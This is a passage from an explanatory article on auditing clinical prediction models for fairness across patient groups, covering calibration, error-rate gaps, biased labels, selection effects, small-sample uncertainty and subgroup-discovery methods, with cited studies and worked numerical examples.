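Changing one word also leaves the rest of the record intact, including the oxygen reading and past diagnoses. If an oximeter failed to detect a Black patient's low oxygen, a model may produce the same falsely reassuring output whether the description uses "Black" or "White" and therefore pass the test.

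## Can an audit show that a model is fair?

In a typical fairness audit, an auditor runs a finished model on patients who were not in its training data. The auditor calculates sensitivity, false positive rate, calibration and AUROC separately for each group, and treats a large difference between groups as a sign of unfairness. This requires only the model's predictions, the recorded outcomes and each patient's group, so a hospital can audit a model even if the seller keeps its inner workings secret.

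Influential papers rarely report such audits in full. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers, 23 on models for cardiovascular disease and 22 on models for COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric. Comparisons of AUROC or similar measures between sexes or races were somewhat common, but the papers rarely discussed what the differences meant for fairness. Of the 24 papers with data on race or ethnicity, 18 drew more than half of their participants from a single group. The review covered only two diseases and papers old enough to have gathered citations, so newer work may do better.

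### Why the best possible model can fail

Even if a model predicts as accurately as possible for every group, its sensitivity will usually differ between them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to differences between the groups themselves.

Under covariate shift, the mix of features differs between groups, but patients with the same features have the same risk whatever their group. The earlier example, in which each patient had a known risk of either 30% or 5%, is a case of this. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second had the higher risk, and the model's sensitivity was 86% in the first group and 60% in the second.

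In outcome shift, the groups have the same features, but those features relate to the disease differently. Suppose half of each group has a warning sign. The risk is 30% with the sign in the first group and 15% in the second, and 5% without it in both. If the groups are the same size, the best model that doesn't use group membership predicts 22.5% for everyone with the sign, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. The best model that uses group membership gets both risks right. At a 10% threshold, both models flag everyone with the sign, so both have a sensitivity of 86% in the first group and 75% in the second.

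| How the groups differ | Best model without group membership | Best model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Different features | Calibrated in each group, unequal error rates | Calibrated in each group, unequal error rates |
| Different link between features and disease | Miscalibrated within groups, unequal error rates | Calibrated in each group, unequal error rates |

An auditor who required equal sensitivity would reject all of these models, even though nobody could make better predictions from the same information. Pfohl and colleagues identify one simple situation in which equal error rates are guaranteed, where the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in ill patients from both, and the model does not use group membership. Such a model is generally miscalibrated within groups, as the impossibility theorems imply.

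The result of an audit can depend on which fairness measure it uses. *seeBias* (2025) describes a model, tested on data from 58,648 people, that predicted whether patients' hearts would start beating again after cardiac arrest. Sensitivity and false positive rates differed little between racial groups, but positive predictive value was notably lower for Black patients.

Testing each group separately can also miss errors in how a model ranks patients from different groups. Suppose one patient in each group will have a heart attack next year and another will have one in five years. The model gives the first group's patients scores of 20% and 10%, and the second group's 8% and 4%. The order is correct within each group, but the second group's more urgent patient ranks below both patients in the first. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the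 probability that, in a pair of patients from different groups, the one who has the event sooner also has the higher score.

### Comparing like with like

To find out what lies behind a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, weighted to resemble that group:

difference = result in group a − result in the population weighted to match group a

Each patient's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with the same features belongs to group a. In the covariate-shift example, with 1,000 people in each group, 700 of the 2,000 have high-risk features. If the auditor weights the population so that a fifth have those features, as in the second group, sensitivity is 60%. This equals the second group's actual sensitivity, so the features explain the gap.

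In the outcome-shift example, the groups have the same features, so weighting changes nothing. Sensitivity is 75% in the second group and 82% overall. The auditor then knows that the same features correspond to different risks in the two groups, and can look for a missing feature, a biased label or a faulty measurement. An oximeter that reads too high on darker skin could produce this pattern.

An auditor can also match patients on the model's score instead of their features, which tests whether the same score means the same risk in each group.

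Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on American census data rather than medical data. Differences in features explained much of why a model predicted income better for some racial groups than for others, but they generally did not explain much of the variation between groups when a model predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

A model can pass these tests and still predict poorly. If risk depends only on the features, any model that ignores group membership will show no difference between groups after matching on features. For example, a model might have learned little about a condition found mostly in a group with little data. The weighted comparison would then attribute the group's poor results to its features. Auditors therefore need to check separately that the model fits each group well.

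### Patients missing from the audit

All these comparisons can mislead if the audit data don't represent the people the hospital wants to serve. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 are ill. The hospital's data include 80% of the healthy people in both groups, but only half of the ill people in the first group and a quarter of those in the second. The data then contain 100 ill people out of 740 in the first group (13.5%) and 50 out of 690 in the second (7.2%).

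A model with average predictions of 13.5% and 7.2% would look well calibrated in this audit, even though the true rate is 20% in both groups. Reweighting the data by patients' features will not reveal the problem, because the data contain no information about how many ill people are missing.

Pfohl and colleagues work out which kinds of selection do this damage. If people's chance of being in the data depends only on their features or group, the best model that uses both remains correct for the full population. If it depends only on whether they are ill, the risks that model predicts are wrong, but the same score still means the same risk in every group. If it depends on both illness and group, as in the example, the predicted risks are wrong and the same score can mean different risks in different groups. The auditor can't tell from the data alone which of these applies, and so has to make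 an assumption or find out how people came to be in the data.

### Checking a model against the same faulty records

Auditors usually take their labels from the same records as the developer, so the same diagnoses are missing. Suppose doctors have recorded every case in one group but only half of the cases in another, mostly the typical ones. A model trained on these records will be better at finding typical cases than atypical ones.

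| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded as ill | 200 | 100 |
| Recorded as ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Ill but unrecorded, and flagged | 0 | 30 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 55% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity perfectly according to the records, but it misses 40 ill patients in the first group and 90 in the second. The records also understate its positive predictive value in the second group, because the 30 patients it found whose illness was not recorded count as false alarms.

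According to *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), errors in test labels make fairness audits unreliable. An auditor can respond by calculating how the results would change under different assumptions about the missing cases. In the example, an auditor who assumed that doctors had missed 100 cases in the second group, but made no assumption about which ones, could conclude only that the model's true sensitivity for that group was between 40% and 90%. The model might be much worse for the second group than for the first, or somewhat better.

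Such calculations can still rule out some explanations. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examined whether the racial gaps in COMPAS would disappear if white defendants actually reoffended as often as Black defendants appeared to. Under most of the assumptions tested, the gaps would be larger than those observed.

Auditors can also look for suspicious labels by training a second model and checking where its predictions disagree with the recorded labels. Parikh and colleagues tested this on medical images and found it works less well when the second model has learned the systematic errors in those labels. They treat the results as signs of possible label bias rather than estimates of its size. A small set of images with correct labels gives more direct evidence.

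### When a group has fifteen deaths

Suppose a model predicts deaths in hospital, and 15 patients from one group died in the test data. If the model flagged 12 of them, its observed sensitivity for that group is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 93%. With 150 deaths and the same observed sensitivity, the interval would run from 73% to 86%. Both intervals use the Wilson method, which *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for such audits, uses for sensitivity.

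For measuring sensitivity, the number of ill patients matters more than the size of the group. If 1.5% of patients die, a group with 15 deaths has about 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 80% in one group and 70% in another, an auditor would need about 290 deaths in each group, or nearly 20,000 patients per group.

Some common methods, such as bootstrapping, can understate this uncertainty. Bootstrapping estimates an interval by repeatedly drawing patients at random from the test data, with replacement. If a group has five ill patients and the model flagged all five, every draw gives a sensitivity of 100%, so the interval has no width. For the same five patients, the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cautions against bootstrap intervals in extremely small groups and proposes tests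 that adapt to group size.

An audit may find no gap between groups because none exists, because a group is too small to reveal one, or because the auditor looked at the wrong features. Roy and colleagues point out that the output looks the same in each case. In simulations, they tested a tool that tries to identify the cause of a gap. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly when given the right list of features that might act as proxies for group membership. With the wrong list, it failed in all 48 cases where the model caused the gap, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

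### Getting more from a few reliable labels

Labels are sometimes scarce because an expert has to produce them. Reading one discharge summary can take a clinician ten minutes, so a hospital with 30,000 summaries might have labels for only a few hundred. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) presents a way to use data from unlabelled patients in a fairness audit as well.

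Within each group, the method uses the labelled patients to learn how the true outcome relates to the model's score and other facts, such as age and insurance. It then estimates each unlabelled patient's probability of being ill. Estimated sensitivity is the sum of these probabilities among flagged patients, divided by the sum among all patients. If two flagged patients have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 and one unflagged patient has a probability of 0.2, the estimate is 1.3/1.5, or 87%.

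Gao and Gronsbell used 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients to audit a model that identifies depression from discharge summaries. They found no significant difference in sensitivity or false positive rate between White and non-White patients. Adding the unlabelled patients reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by at least 43.5%. This makes the confidence intervals about a quarter narrower, the same improvement as increasing the number of labelled patients from 872 to roughly 1,540.

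This helps, but the labelled patients must be a random sample, at least within each group. Diagnoses from ordinary care don't qualify, because doctors choose whom to test. The method also needs correct labels and enough of them. In simulations with only 100 labelled patients, its intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, though other methods did no better.

An older method relies on a strong assumption about how scores relate to illness, and it can be unreliable when that assumption is false. In a simulation of this case with 400 labelled patients, its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labelled patients, they contained it less than 40% of the time, because the intervals became narrower around the wrong value.

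### Differences within a category

Most American audits use broad racial and ethnic categories such as "Asian" or "Hispanic". In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department where some patients had identified themselves more specifically. They divided four broad categories into 26 groups and tested how well models predicted hospital admission, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours.

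Performance often varied more within the broad categories than between them. For example, predictions of hospital admission were worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, but better for Salvadoran patients. All three predictions were worse for Brazilian patients, whom the dataset classifies as White, than for White patients overall. In 34 of the 48 combinations of outcome, broad category and performance measure, at least one smaller group differed significantly from its broad category after correction for the number of tests.

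Even the best possible model would produce some of these differences, since the groups also differed in their symptoms and in how often they had each outcome. But the relationship between symptoms and outcomes differed too, so the broad categories hide information that could improve predictions.

More detailed categories make the shortage of patients worse. Korean patients made 774 of the visits, and about 23 of those would have led to a return visit at the average rate of 3%. Only about a fifth of all patients gave a more specific answer than their broad category. Combining race with age, sex and insurance would produce even smaller groups.

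### Searching for badly served patients

An auditor can use an algorithm to find patients for whom a model performs poorly, rather than choosing the groups in advance. The method in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) split 3,550 people into those for whom a model performed well and those for whom it performed poorly. Black participants made up 27.2% of the group with poor performance and 13.5% of the other. The group with poor performance also had lower incomes and higher blood pressure, and an audit by race alone would have missed these differences.

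A search across many groups may find differences that exist only by chance. If a model's true sensitivity is 80% in each of 100 groups, and each group has 20 ill patients, the worst group will typically have an observed sensitivity of about 55%.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, try to control this risk with what they call an unfairness tree. For each characteristic, such as age, the algorithm orders patients by that characteristic and compares where the predicted and actual events fall. It then shuffles the data 500 times to see how large a mismatch chance alone would produce. If a mismatch is too large to be chance, the algorithm splits the patients where the mismatch is greatest and repeats the search in each group.

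In simulations with 1,000 patients and a perfectly calibrated model, the tree reported a difference in 4.8% of runs, close to the intended 5%. It detected large errors in 94% of runs. When the errors were small, it identified the characteristics responsible only 6% of the time.

Neher and Wolfson then examined six models that predict death after a heart attack, using data from a trial with 30,510 eligible patients. All six seemed generally well calibrated across the full set of patients. But one underestimated risk for a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and whose symptoms took longer to improve. It also overestimated risk for a group of 5,993 American patients without severe heart failure.

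These estimates are exploratory because the same patients were used to find the groups and to measure the errors, which tends to make the errors look larger than they are. The safeguard against false positives also applies to each split separately, not to the whole tree. Results were similar in a separate set of patients, so the main patterns are less likely to be due to chance.

### Separating the search from the test

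*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that uses one sample to sort patients into "pockets" whose features predict the outcome in similar ways, then measures the model's errors on a different sample. The pockets do not depend on race, sex or the model's errors. The audit also lists pockets with too few patients to test and states how large an error the data can rule out.

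They applied this to synthetic data based on the algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. After they converted its score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, the overall average was 1.35, close to the observed 1.36. But the predictions were 0.78 conditions too low in a pocket of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the records. They were too high in the other four pockets, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average.

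The audit also separated two sources of the racial gap. First, Black patients' records were more likely than White patients' to fall in the pocket where the score was too low for everyone (49% compared with 33%). Second, within that pocket, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. Correcting the pocket's average would help with the first source but not the second.

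In most simulations with no real error, the method raised a false alarm in at most about 5% of runs. When patients from the same hospital tended to have similar outcomes, the false alarm rate for errors affecting everyone in a pocket rose to 9%. The method can also miss errors that cancel out within a pocket.

Small groups remained a problem in an audit of a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. The data came from 147 hospitals, but the researchers could not compare Hispanic and White patients within pockets, because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in about four hospitals.

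### What an audit can establish

An audit can often show that a model is wrong for a particular group. If the labels are reliable and a group's observed risk is clearly twice its predicted risk, the model needs correcting, whatever the cause. It is harder to show that a model has no important gap, because an audit can miss one and find no statistically significant difference.

The auditor should first decide how large a gap would be acceptable, then check whether the gap's entire confidence interval falls within that limit. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points of sensitivity. An interval from −2 to +3 would support the claim that the gap is acceptable, while one from −8 to +12 would not, although neither gap is statistically significant. If sensitivity is about 80%, keeping the interval within the limit takes nearly 500 ill patients in each group, even when the observed gap is zero.

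| Claim | Audit that could support it |
|---|---|
| The predicted risks are accurate for a particular group | A calibration check on new patients from that group, with reliable outcomes |
| Any gap in sensitivity is acceptably small | An interval for the gap that lies entirely within a limit set in advance |
| Differences in recorded features explain a gap | A weighted comparison, after checking that the model fits each group well |
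| The model finds illness equally well where doctors miss it | An independent, accurate test in a random sample of each group |
| A newly found group is badly served | A search in one sample and a test in another |
| Using the model improves care for each group | A comparison of patients' health with and without the model |

An audit's findings about fairness apply only to the population it covered, since a model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another.

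Modenesi and colleagues ran such an audit on the synthetic care data, testing a model trained to predict chronic conditions instead of cost. For pockets containing 98% of Black patients' records, they could rule out an average racial gap of more than half a condition. They could do this only because the data included a measure of health as well as cost.
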